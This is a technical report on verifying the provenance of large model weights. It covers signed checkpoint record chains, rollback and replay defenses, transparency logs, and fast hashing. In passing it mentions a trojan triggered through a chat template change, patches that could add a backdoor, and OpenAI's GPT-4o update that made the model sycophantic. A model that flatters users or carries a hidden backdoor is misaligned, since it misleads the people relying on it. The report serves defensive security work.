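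1. The digest of the downloaded files equals the one in R₃, because the developer computed it from those files.
2. The signatures on R₃ and R₂ verify, because the developer used its real key.
3. R₃ contains the digest of R₂, and R₂ contains the digest of R₁, because the developer copied both correctly.
4. The versions and times are in order, because the developer chose them.
5. R₁ and R₀ are genuine and pass as before.

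The chain is valid even though the model has no connection with V0. The developer could have done this with any X, since it can hash any file and sign a record containing the result. The check doesn't use the weights of V1 or V2, so it gives the same result for a true descendant and an unrelated model. Comparing H(V1) with H(X) wouldn't help, because the digests of two closely related checkpoints differ as much as those of unrelated ones. The link in R₂ records the developer's claim of descent but provides no evidence for it.

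Adding fields does not solve this, because the developer can include the digests of a real patching tool and a real dataset that it never used on V1. Tan and colleagues describe claims as verifiable once someone has signed them and bound them to a model's digest, but a user can verify only that the claims refer to this exact file.

A patch is a partial exception. If R₂ also included the patch's digest, anyone with V1 and the patch could apply it and check whether the result hashes to H(V2). A patch exists between any two files, but one from V1 to an unrelated model X would be very large. A 10 MB patch has 80 million bits, so it can turn V1 into at most about 2^(80 million) different files. There are about 2^(1.1 trillion) possible 140 GB files, so there is practically no chance that a patch that small could produce an independently trained X. A small patch that works is therefore good evidence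 that most of V2 came from V1, though the patch could still add a backdoor. This does not help with V1 itself, because fine-tuning can change every weight and make the patch nearly as large as the model.

A link can also be false by accident, without anyone involved in the signing lying. In the podcast, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint before the jobs restarted from it. If an automated pipeline had signed the final model, the model's record would have shown the intended history and omitted the tampering.

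Conversely, someone can hide a model's descent by downloading V2, discarding its records, changing one weight and publishing the result as an original model under a new R₀. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that people who redistribute checkpoints can falsify the accompanying documentation. A record chain can't reveal this copying because the copy has a new digest and no link back to V2.

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a prototype in which signers have a motive to register unrelated models. A supplier sells training data in a series of deliveries at irregular intervals, and each buyer must register a model made from the latest delivery or the supply stops. The registration contains the model's hash, a time, and pointers to the delivery and to the record of the buyer's previous model. A program on a blockchain checks that the pointers lead to records of the right type and owner. A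 buyer who wants to keep receiving data without training anything can register the hash of any file. Oda lists fabricated reports among the threats, but the on-chain mechanism does not check whether a hash belongs to a model trained on the data.

A chain identifies who is to blame for a false claim. The developer signed a statement that X was a patched V1 and will find it hard to disown. CoSAI explicitly relies on this in its claimant model, in which users decide whether to trust a signer, believe what that signer has validly signed, and lower their trust if a claim turns out to be false.

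This works only if someone discovers that a record is false. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that because training is not deterministic, nobody can reconstruct a training run's provenance afterward, so the record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was made. If so, a false record of fine-tuning would be very hard to disprove from the records alone. Quantization is easier to check, as Liu and Tsai's bit-for-bit reproductions show.

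### Signed lists of files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the signing format behind much of current practice, covers one model at a time. It grew out of the software library whose first stable version Google announced in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file containing a list of the model's files with their digests, an optional section for notes, and one signature over the whole list. To verify a model, the software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list.

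Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on one of IBM's small Granite models. The signed model passes verification at first, but fails after one configuration file is deleted. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine V1's weights with V2's tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. A signed list would also have exposed the chat template update that triggered the trojan on Hugging Face, unless the account that made the update had signed a new list.

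Signers can use an ordinary private key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a service that lets them sign without keeping a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training job proves its identity, for example through a company account, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, so a rogue insider cannot secretly sign a model in the company's name. This protection depends on the company watching the log, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises.

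Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made NGC the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signatures. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against earlier tampering. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. It also considers another signature at publication worthwhile.

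NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Meta's Llama 3.1, and its instructions have users verify models with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid NVIDIA signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but it is not a statement by Meta.

Other companies have followed. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names IBM and Cohere as adopters, and Maruseac describes how Kaggle's software signs models as people upload them. But the tools are still new. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes, and Maruseac reports that the first stable release caused compatibility problems for early adopters using one of the test formats. Anyone checking V3 several years from now would need software that can still read R₀.

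*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also recommends checking a model's signature before using it as the input for another model. Verifying V0 before fine-tuning it would protect an honest contractor from a corrupted V0, but outsiders would have to take the contractor's word that it ran the check and that it then fine-tuned V0 rather than another model.

### From separate signatures to a chain

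An OMS signature does not refer to the model's previous version, so OMS signatures on V0, V1, V2 and V3 would be four separate endorsements. CoSAI places this at the first of three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the signatures cover |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files and the identity of the signer |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also the relationships between a model and the things it depends on, such as its parent |
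| 3. Structured attestations | Also detailed claims about development, properties and compliance, which software can check against a company's policies |

A record chain belongs mainly at level 2, though its code, data and evaluation fields extend into level 3. CoSAI outlines signature chaining but does not specify a record format or a procedure for checking records. It notes that a company with a full chain will often depend on suppliers who have only basic signatures, and will need a way to use partial evidence. In the running example, if a contractor signed V1 at level 1, the developer would have a valid signature but no link to V0.

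OpenSSF plans to add such claims in version 2 of its format. Maruseac's examples include a statement that one model is a quantization of another. A signature file can currently hold only one kind of statement, so a model with a long history could come with tens of signature and attestation files. The initial proposal is to put the attestations in a single file, one per line. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, the GitHub user ralphbean describes each line as a separately signed statement about the digest of the whole model.

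Maruseac mentions that somebody could delete a line from a file with this layout. A distributor could remove an unfavorable test result, for instance, and the remaining lines would still verify. Hash links would partly solve this. If each line contained the digest of the one before, deleting a line from the middle would break the next link, but deleting the last line would leave a shorter file that still passed.

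OpenSSF also has a new group working on end-to-end provenance. The group aims to extend Atlas, an Intel project for recording verifiable metadata throughout a model's life. Among other questions, it is considering how far back along a chain a verifier should check. With four records, the verifier should clearly check them all, but a model with hundreds of ancestors might need signed summaries.

Some developers already keep linked records for their own use. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, lists five stages that each produce a provenance file: two rounds of training, conversion of the files, deployment and benchmark tests. One copy of each provenance file stays beside the files it describes, and another goes into a central registry, which makes the history easier to find. An outsider would also need signatures or an independently stored digest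 to detect edits by someone with access to both copies.

### Two internet drafts

Sharif's draft of March 2026 describes the records in more detail than CoSAI does. The draft defines five types of record, covering training data, weights, quantization, deployment on a server, and each answer the model gives. An auditor starts with the signature on an answer and works back through the records for the server and the weights to the training data, checking every signature and hash on the way.

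This chain follows one model through the stages of its production, whereas the chain from V0 to V3 follows successive versions. The draft's quantization record identifies the source weights, but the draft has no record type for fine-tuning or patching. Its record for a set of weights has a field for the hash of the training-data record but none for a parent model. V3's record would therefore lead back to V2, but V2's would lead to the data the developer used for the patch, so the records would not connect V3 to the audited V0.

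The quantization record has to list the errors in the layers, and these would probably be large if the claim about the source model were false. A verifier with both model files could recompute the errors and catch the false claim. The draft's steps for checking the full chain don't include this recomputation, so a verifier who only reads the signed figures still has to trust the signer.

Sharif's draft has since expired, but a separate draft on the same subject, *Sovereign Tensor Container (STC) and Provenance (STP) Specifications* (Somaratne, 2026), runs until March 2027. Somaratne's draft puts the provenance inside the weight file, in a required block that holds a description of the training data, a chain of certificates identifying the developer and a SHA-256 digest of the weights. The required block does not include a link to a previous checkpoint. Anyone who copies the file also copies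 its provenance. CoSAI prefers a separate signature file, because otherwise every model format would need its own extension.

The signatures in NVIDIA's catalog and on IBM's Granite models accompany files that people can download. A company that keeps its weights private could also publish checkpoint records, since a 32-byte digest reveals practically nothing about 140 GB of weights. An auditor who had hashed V0 during the audit could confirm that R₀ refers to the same file. Customers would have no file to hash, so they could check the links and signatures but could not perform the first step, which ties the chain to the model they are using.

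## How a receiver detects rollback, replay and withheld updates

Suppose a company downloads the model from a hub that stopped updating its copy after R₁. The hub sends V1, R₀ and R₁. Every check from V1 back to the audit report succeeds, and every record is true. But the developer released V2 three weeks ago to fix a serious fault in V1. R₁ contains nothing about R₂ because the contractor signed it before R₂ existed. The company has received the same bytes an honest hub would have sent a month ago, when V1 was the newest version. It cannot tell from those bytes alone that they are out of date, so it needs evidence from outside the chain.

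### Four attacks

| Attack | In the running example | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Someone resends last month's signed statement that V1 is the newest version | An expiry date or a random challenge in the statement |
| Rollback | A company that has V2 gets V1 and installs it | A stored version number that never goes down |
| Withholding | A hub hides R₂ from a company that has V1 | A statement that the developer re-signs often, or a random challenge |
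| Fork | The developer signs two different R₂s and shows one to the auditor and the other to everyone else | A transparency log with independent witnesses |

An outsider without a signing key can only reuse old messages, so rollback and withholding usually involve a replay. CSUM's tokens stop a satellite from accepting an old update again, but a satellite that receives nothing cannot detect whether a new update exists.

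The Update Framework is a design for protecting any software update system, and Uptane is a standard that applies much the same design to road vehicles. The Update Framework's *Security* calls withholding updates an "indefinite freeze attack". The Update Framework defines rollback by comparing the offered version with the newest one the receiver already knew about, while Uptane compares it with the one installed. Sending V1 to a company that has never heard of V2 is not a rollback under either definition, so a rollback check will not catch it.

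### Version numbers that never go down

The Update Framework stops rollback by having each receiver save the signed files it accepts, with their version numbers, to storage that survives a restart. The receiver then refuses any replacement with a lower number. A company that has accepted R₂ stores the number 2, so it rejects R₁ if someone resends it. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021) describes the same defense for firmware, using a sequence number that only increases.

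Programmers can still get this simple check wrong. Cybersecurity Help, which catalogs software vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in the rollback checks of the Go-language version of The Update Framework that could let a remote attacker force receivers to install older software.

Uptane uses two numbers to prevent rollback, a version number on each instruction and a release counter on each image. Vehicles get their instructions from a server called the Director, which signs new ones automatically. An attacker who took over the Director could sign a new instruction, with a higher version number, to install an old and faulty image. The manufacturer therefore sets the release counter using keys kept offline, and the vehicle refuses any image whose counter is lower than that of its current one. A model hub that signs its own listings would need something similar, because listing 51 could be new and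 still point to V1.

A company installing the model for the first time has no stored number to compare R₁ with, so it will accept R₁.

Restoring a cloud machine from a snapshot creates the same problem. Suppose the company saves a complete copy of its rented machine while the machine runs V1, then installs V2. A month later the disk fails and the company restores the copy. V1's weights, R₁ and the stored number 1 are all restored together and match, so the machine will accept R₁ as current. An intruder with access to the company's cloud account could restore the copy on purpose. The same rollback can happen in normal operation if the company starts extra machines from an old saved image during busy periods.

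The stored number therefore has to be kept where a restore doesn't change it. The company could keep it in a small separate database that its machines can raise but not lower, though restoring an old backup of that database would undo the protection. A counter in a chip on the physical server would survive the restore, but the cloud provider may start the machine on a different server. It is simpler to treat every restored machine as new and keep it from answering users until it has fetched a current statement from the developer.

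In a "fast-forward" attack, someone with a stolen key signs a very high version number, so that every genuine update afterward looks like a rollback. Under The Update Framework, receivers delete the affected stored files once the developer has replaced the keys.

### Statements that expire

Withholding works because a signature stays valid forever. The Update Framework gives signed statements an expiry date and has the developer publish four files:

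- The root file lists the public keys for the other three.
- The targets file lists the digests and sizes of the files to install.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file.
- The timestamp file contains the version number of the current snapshot file and usually its digest.

An automated process re-signs the timestamp file often, even when nothing has changed. For a model, the targets file could list the newest checkpoint record along with the model's files. After updating its list of keys, a receiver makes these checks, all with the time *T* at which it started:

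```
Timestamp:  signature valid; version not lower than the stored one;
            expiry later than T
Snapshot:   signature valid; version and any digest match the timestamp file;
            no targets version lower than before; expiry later than T
Targets:    signature valid; version matches the snapshot file;
            expiry later than T
Model:      size and digests match the targets file
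```

Suppose the developer signs a timestamp file every morning at 08:00 that is valid for 24 hours, and releases V2 on Monday at 09:00. A hub can hide V2 by continuing to send Monday's timestamp file, which names the old snapshot. On Tuesday at 08:00 the file expires and the company's check fails, so the hub has hidden V2 for 23 hours. On this schedule, a hub can hide a release for at most 24 hours, plus any error in the company's clock.

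The company now knows that something is wrong, but it still doesn't have V2. The Update Framework can't stop an attacker who controls the connection from blocking updates, and it leaves the response to the software that uses it. If the company shuts the model down whenever a timestamp expires, anyone who can block its traffic for a day can take its service offline. If it keeps running V1, someone needs to investigate the alarm soon.

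A 140 GB checkpoint takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits per second, and the developer could withdraw it during that time. A careful company would fetch the timestamp file again before using the model.

Shorter expiry times reduce how long an attacker can withhold an update, but they require a signing key on a machine that is always online. The Update Framework considers this a minimal risk to receivers, because the timestamp key cannot approve new files. A thief could still use the key to keep hiding V2. Uptane allows carmakers to keep the keys offline instead, but warns that signing by hand encourages longer expiry times.

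All of this depends on the receiver's clock. According to Uptane, a vehicle will accept expired statements if its clock is too far behind, and will reject valid ones and be unable to update if its clock is too far ahead. So a vehicle must get a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on. Uptane advises against taking that time from civilian GPS because fake signals are common.

The snapshot file also prevents mix-and-match attacks, in which a receiver gets files that are each genuine but don't belong together. For example, if the developer releases base weights and adapters separately, a hub could pair the new adapter with the old base. Every signature would verify, even though no one might have tested that combination.

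### A random challenge

A receiver without a reliable clock can ask the developer directly:

```
Ask:     the company sends a new random 32-byte number c
Answer:  the developer signs [c, version 2, H(R₂)] and returns it
Check:   the signature verifies and the answer contains c
```

Nobody could have signed this answer before the company chose *c*, so an answer recorded last month fails. The company also learns about V2 without waiting for anything to expire. A restored machine can use this method too, if it draws fresh randomness first. Otherwise, if the saved copy included the state of its random number generator, the machine might send the same *c* twice and accept an old answer.

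The drawback is that the developer must be online and sign a separate answer for each check. A million checks a day need a million signatures, whereas one timestamp file serves every receiver and any hub can pass it on. Uptane applies the same idea to reports sent by receivers. Each computer in a vehicle reports which image it has installed and includes a random number or counter that changes with every update cycle, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

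A challenge does not protect a receiver against a dishonest developer. It also makes forks easier, because the developer can see who is asking and give different receivers different answers.

### Transparency logs

The developer could fork the chain by signing one record, R₂, for the repaired V2 and another, R₂′, for the unrelated model X. It could then show R₂ to the auditor and R₂′ to its customers, with a fresh timestamp file for each. Both groups would see rising version numbers and unexpired signatures. They would discover the fork only by comparing what they had received.

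A transparency log lets them compare one short value instead of the whole history. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each node is the hash of the two below it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a log for the certificates that identify websites, and note that the mechanism would work for any binary data. With the four checkpoint records as entries, the tree is:

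```
            root₄
           /     \
         ab       cd
        /  \     /  \
       a    b   c    d
       |    |   |    |
       R₀   R₁  R₂   R₃

a = H(0 ‖ R₀), and likewise b, c and d
ab = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)        cd = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
root₄ = H(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd)
```

The 0 and 1 at the start of each input distinguish records from internal nodes, so nobody can present an internal node as a record. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a "tree head".

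An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For R₂ the proof is the pair [d, ab], and the company checks it as follows:

```
c  = H(0 ‖ R₂)
cd = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
H(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd) must equal root₄
```

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head when the log held only R₀, R₁ and R₂. Its root was root₃ = H(1 ‖ ab ‖ c). To show that root₄ continues that log, the operator sends [c, d, ab], and the auditor checks two equations:

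```
H(1 ‖ ab ‖ c)              must equal root₃
H(1 ‖ ab ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ d))   must equal root₄
```

The same ab and c appear in both equations, so the first three records have not changed. If the operator had replaced R₂ with R₂′, c would differ, and satisfying both equations would require a hash collision.

With four records, sending the whole chain would be just as easy. The proofs become useful when many developers share a log. In a log with a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof at most 21.

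An inclusion proof doesn't show that a record is the newest. The log never deletes R₁, so a hub can supply a valid proof for it years after V2 appears. To find the newest record, the company has to read every entry for the model up to a recent tree head, or rely on a timestamp file that names the record.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a log to a service that looks up people's encryption keys, and argues that a log is useless if nobody monitors it. Users can search the log for keys registered under their own email addresses. Similarly, a developer could watch for records that someone else had signed in its name, and an auditor could watch for models recorded as descendants of V0. Valsorda's original design had a gap of the kind described above, because the operator could hide new entries from monitors by serving them an old tree head. The fix, which took about 15 lines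 of code, was to check when outside parties had last signed the tree head.

Valsorda's log entries contain hashes in place of email addresses and keys, which protects users' privacy while still letting them find their own entries. A developer with private weights could likewise publish digests, but it would have to leave the model's name readable or give monitors another way to find its records.

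### Witnesses

A dishonest operator can fork the log itself by keeping two trees and showing each to a different group, and each group's consistency proofs would still verify. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that, without further mechanisms, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next one. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can establish that a log only grows, but ruling out forks takes a group of witnesses and a minimum number that must sign.

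That minimum determines how many witnesses must cheat or fail before a fork is possible. If *N* of *M* witnesses must sign each tree head, at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both of any two conflicting tree heads. An honest witness would never sign both, so all of these witnesses must have cheated or failed. With 15 witnesses, a single bad one could be enough for a fork if the minimum is 8, but it takes seven if the minimum is 11. A witness restored from an old backup counts as bad here, because it may have lost the tree head it last signed.

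Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 purpose-built witness devices. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the devices might not fail independently, and the article calls for more organizations to take part. An earlier network that used the team's software covered several logs, including Sigstore's.

Receivers and monitors also have to rely on some of the same witnesses. Contributors to Sigsum, a transparency log project, pointed out on its mailing list (2022) that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented that witness with a fork. If a receiver and a monitor trust completely separate sets of witnesses, they noted, the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

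The developer could ship R₂ with its inclusion proof, the tree head and the witnesses' signatures, and a company could check all of it without contacting the log. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) proposes a similar package for websites, in which an inclusion proof and several parties' signatures form the certificate. But witnesses don't read the entries, so they would sign a tree that contained R₂′ and its false claim about X, provided everyone saw the same tree.

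### An audit approval that has to be renewed every day

One-way hash chains add little to the delivery of model updates, but they are well suited to showing that an auditor still stands by an approval. The idea comes from certificate management. *Scalable certificate validation and simplified PKI management* (Micali, 2002) describes a scheme in which a secure device generates a series of *n* hash values and hands over only the last one. The certificate issuer cannot readily get at the others.

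An auditor could use the same arrangement to approve V2 for a year:

```
Set up:   choose a secret x; compute H(x), H²(x), ..., H³⁶⁵(x)
Approve:  sign [H(R₂), the start date, H³⁶⁵(x)]
Day i:    publish vᵢ = H³⁶⁵⁻ⁱ(x)
Check:    hash vᵢ i times; the result must equal H³⁶⁵(x)
```

On day 100 the auditor publishes H²⁶⁵(x), and a company hashes it 100 times to reach the signed value. If a hub sends the previous day's value, H²⁶⁶(x), hashing it 100 times gives H³⁶⁶(x), which doesn't match the signed value, so the check fails. If the auditor finds a problem with V2, it stops publishing. From the next day, nobody can show a current value, and companies treat the approval as lapsed.

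This avoids the flaw that lets a CSUM receiver forge updates, because the auditor signed the digest of R₂ together with the end of the chain in advance. The daily value can only renew that one approval, so anyone can safely copy it and pass it on.

The obvious alternative is for the auditor to sign a dated statement every day:

| | Daily chain value | Daily signature |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes | 256 bytes for 2048-bit RSA, plus the statement |
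| Work to check it on day *i* | *i* hashes, or one with yesterday's value | One signature check |
| Secret in daily use | *x*, which can renew one approval | A signing key |
| What it can express | This approval still stands | Anything, including which version is newest |
| Approvals covered | One | Any number |
| Lifetime | 365 days | As long as the key lasts |

The chain is hardly more efficient than signatures. Over a year, the daily values take up about 12 KB and the RSA signatures 93 KB. But a company that checks for the first time on day 365 has to compute 365 hashes. Even at 16 microseconds each, the average for one check in Gangwal and Paliwal's test, that takes about 6 milliseconds, longer than verifying an RSA signature. An auditor with a thousand approved models would also have to publish a thousand chain values a day, when it could sign one list instead.

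*QuasiModo*, a paper on certificate revocation, describes an improvement on the basic scheme that replaces the chain with a Merkle tree, so the size of a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. For 365 daily periods, a proof requires sending and computing about nine hashes. The paper also credits Aiello, Lodha and Ostrovsky with a method that covers a whole group of certificates with one proof.

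The chain's main advantage is that the auditor can lock its signing key away for the year. The machine that publishes the daily values holds only *x*, and a thief who steals *x* can keep renewing one approval until its end date but cannot approve another model. An auditor could get much of the same protection from a separate signing key that companies accept only for renewals, but every company would have to enforce that restriction, whereas the chain has it built in.

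Pauses in approval are a weak point. Suppose the auditor suspends its approval from day 50 to day 60 and resumes on day 61. Anyone can then compute the values for the missing days by repeatedly hashing the day 61 value. A company that kept using V2 during the pause could later produce the value for day 55 and claim that the approval was in force. With daily signatures, only the auditor could fill the gap, by backdating a statement. An auditor who expects disputes should put each day's value in a transparency log, which would show when it appeared.

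A missing value also has several possible causes. The auditor may have withdrawn its approval, its server may have failed, or someone may be blocking the company's connection. A valid value doesn't rule out a newer version, since the auditor might still approve V2 after V3 appears. The scheme works against a hub that keeps distributing the faulty V1 only if the auditor had approved V1 in this way and stops renewing the approval once the fault is known.

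### Going back to older weights on purpose

An older version of a model is sometimes better than its replacement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

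To a receiver that checks for rollback, this looks like an attack, because someone is replacing newer weights with older ones. The developer can avoid the confusion by adding a new record that contains the old digest. If OpenAI had kept a public record chain, the entries might have looked like this, with W and W′ as the digests of the two sets of weights:

| Version | Date | Weights | Change | Release counter |
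|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | before 24 April | W | earlier update | 3 |
| 8 | 24 April | W′ | further training | 3 |
| 9 | 27 April | W′ | new system prompt | 3 |
| 10 | 28 April | W | return to the weights of version 7 | 3 |

A receiver at version 9 accepts version 10 because its number is higher, and it loads the old weights. If an attacker sends the record for version 7, the receiver rejects it, even though versions 7 and 10 have the same weights. The withdrawn update stays in the history because version 10 links back to versions 9 and 8.

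The last column follows Uptane, which recommends raising an image's release counter only when it is critical that vehicles never go back to an earlier image. The earlier GPT-4o had no fault that serious, so the counter could have stayed at 3 and OpenAI could have authorized the return with an ordinary new record. If version 8 had closed a security hole, the counter would have gone up to 4. To go back, someone would then have had to fetch the offline keys and give the old weights a higher counter. Uptane accepts this inconvenience for the sake of security, but a developer who needs to roll back urgently might not.

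A record chain would also have given outsiders more precise information. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* told users they were back on "an earlier version". Researchers who had tested the model before 24 April could have used the repeated digest W to confirm that OpenAI had declared the same weights as before, though not that its servers were running them. OpenAI also admits it didn't announce the update proactively, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A rule that every change must appear in a public log would have required OpenAI to disclose the update anyway.

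While the return to W was under way, some users were presumably still getting W′ and others already had W. A receiver that accepted only one current version would have raised a false alarm, so the record for version 10 would have needed to allow both for a day.

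## Hashing and distributing very large weights

Checking a record chain starts with hashing the model's files. A minute of hashing hardly matters to a company that downloads V3 once. It matters more to a company that rechecks the weights every time a server starts. It matters even more during reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights. A run can produce a new checkpoint every few minutes, and every machine that generates answers needs a copy.

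### Hash trees over weights

SHA-256 processes a file in order, mixing each piece of input with the result from the previous piece, so a second processor cannot start in the middle. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with only 1.6 billion weights.

A hash tree like the one in a transparency log lets many processors hash separate blocks of weights at the same time. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes. A 140 GB checkpoint has about 17 million of these, and their digests take up 547 MB. A receiver with the right 25 digests can check any one block against the root, so it could reject a damaged block on arrival.

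The leaves of the tree can also be whole files or tensors, the arrays that each hold the weights of one part of the network. Tensor digests can provide some evidence of descent. Suppose R₁ lists a digest for every tensor, and the patch that produced V2 changed only ten of several hundred. A company with V2 can hash its tensors and find that all but ten match the digests the contractor signed in R₁. It then knows that most of V2's tensors are identical to V1's, without having seen V1. Almost none of the tensors in an unrelated model would match. Gan and Ghodsi suggest per-layer digests for this kind of fine-tuning, in which most layers stay frozen. If training changes every tensor, even slightly, no digests match and the comparison is useless.

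### How long 140 GB takes

GPUs, the processors that run most large models, can hash thousands of blocks at once. NVIDIA's *Improve Data Integrity and Security with Accelerated Hash Functions and Merkle Trees* describes a library for this. Gan and Ghodsi wrote their own code and compared it with the CPU hashing that Sigstore uses. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, their fastest tree was between 11 and 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function. SHA-256 gained the least, with a best speedup of about 52 times on an A100, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

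These ratios overstate the GPU's advantage. The GPU computed a tree, while the CPU hashed each model in sequence, even though it had 64 cores and could have computed a tree too.

The largest model they tested took up 8.6 GB. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* is aimed at models larger than 100 GB, which may not fit on one GPU. Its software would load a chunk of the model, hash it, free the memory and load the next. The paper says this cuts checking from minutes to seconds, but its "Performance Results" section is empty.

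The published figures allow a rough extrapolation to 140 GB:

| Basis | GB per second | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, from Gangwal and Paliwal's laptop timings | 0.76 | 3 minutes |
| CPU, from an estimate for 10,000 models | 1.4 to 2.8 | 50 to 100 seconds |
| Moving the weights from CPU to GPU | 32 | 4.4 seconds |
| GPU, from Gan and Ghodsi's SHA-3 tree | about 90 | 1.6 seconds |

The second and third rows use figures from *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*, which estimates that verifying 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours. The last row assumes that the 26 seconds for GPT2-XL was the SHA-3 time, which seems likely because SHA-3 had the largest speedup. If these figures are roughly right, a GPU can hash weights faster than it can receive them, and checking them would add little to a server's startup time.

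### Reading the weights twice

Normally a CPU reads the whole file to hash it, then the loading software reads it again to put the weights on the GPU. With a drive that reads 5 GB per second, each pass over a 140 GB file takes 28 seconds. The second pass is much quicker if the machine can keep the file in memory, but few machines have 140 GB of memory free.

The delay between the two passes is also a security problem, because someone could change the file after the check. Gan and Ghodsi avoid both problems by hashing the weights after loading them into GPU memory. Their method suits GPUDirect, an NVIDIA technology that loads data onto the GPU without passing it through the CPU. However, they tested it only in a compatibility mode that still uses CPU memory. An attacker who can write to GPU memory could still change the weights after the check.

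Loading the weights before checking them is also risky because some model formats, including PyTorch's older one, can run code when a program opens the file, before the check happens.

The tensors are also scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one contiguous buffer before hashing doubles the memory the model needs. Gan and Ghodsi's "in-place" version reads each tensor where it is and needs only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL. It starts a new block at the beginning of every tensor, while the copying version lets blocks run across tensor boundaries, so the two versions generally produce different roots for the same weights. A checkpoint record therefore has to state which version the signer used.

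### Broadcasting a whole checkpoint

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which volunteers around the world supplied the machines that generated answers. The model's 32 billion weights took up 62 GB. A system called SHARDCAST cut each new checkpoint into pieces and sent them through relay servers, so a volunteer's machine could start downloading before the relay had the whole file. Each broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. At that speed, 140 GB would take 32 minutes.

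The relays kept only the last five versions. This saved disk space, and the trainer usually rejected answers from older versions anyway.

After assembling the pieces, each machine computed the SHA-256 digest of the whole file and compared it with the trainer's. If the digests differed, the machine discarded the file and waited for the next checkpoint, since a second download would probably finish too late to be useful. Volunteers had a reason to check because they risked a penalty for submitting answers from the wrong weights. A separate system, TOPLOC, checked the answers.

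One damaged piece could therefore waste a 62 GB download. A hash tree would have identified the bad piece and let the machine fetch only that piece again. Jaghouar and colleagues note that checking each piece would also have let volunteers download from one another without needing trust. They used trusted relays instead, because direct downloads would have revealed volunteers' network addresses to each other, which invites attacks. The relays also delivered the trainer's digest, so unless the trainer had signed it, they could have replaced both file and digest, as a hub can.

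### Sending only the weights that changed

Most of a broadcast like this repeats what the receiver already has. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared the weights of five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights each, before and after single reinforcement learning steps and found that, on average, about 99% of the stored weights were identical.

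The reason is rounding. Training usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, but the model runs on a 16-bit copy in BF16 format. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval needs about 20 steps in the same direction before the 16-bit copy changes.

This also limits what a digest of the 16-bit copy can establish. Two trainers can have identical BF16 weights but different 32-bit weights, so their next checkpoints may differ. To repeat a training step, an auditor needs the 32-bit copy too.

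Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSESync, sends a patch that lists the positions of the changed weights and their new values. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cut the transfer from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and to 108 MB on average in a live run over the public internet. They give these times for a connection of 400 megabits per second:

| Step | Patch | Full checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 2.2 s | 280 s |
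| Decompress and apply | 0.9 s | none |
| Hash the resulting weights | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Total | 3.9 s | 280.8 s |

Each patch comes with a SHA-256 digest of the weights it should produce. The trainer also signs a list of file digests, so whoever stores the patches cannot alter them unnoticed. The trainer publishes a full checkpoint every 50 steps. A machine that joins late, or whose digest does not match, downloads the latest full checkpoint and applies the patches since then. In the experiments, every reconstruction matched.

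The hashing time looks optimistic. It implies 17.5 GB per second, which is at least six times the CPU speeds above, even though the paper's formula applies a single SHA-256 to all the weights in order. Perhaps the software hashed several tensors at once. At 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, hashing would take 5 to 10 seconds, longer than everything else in the patch column combined.

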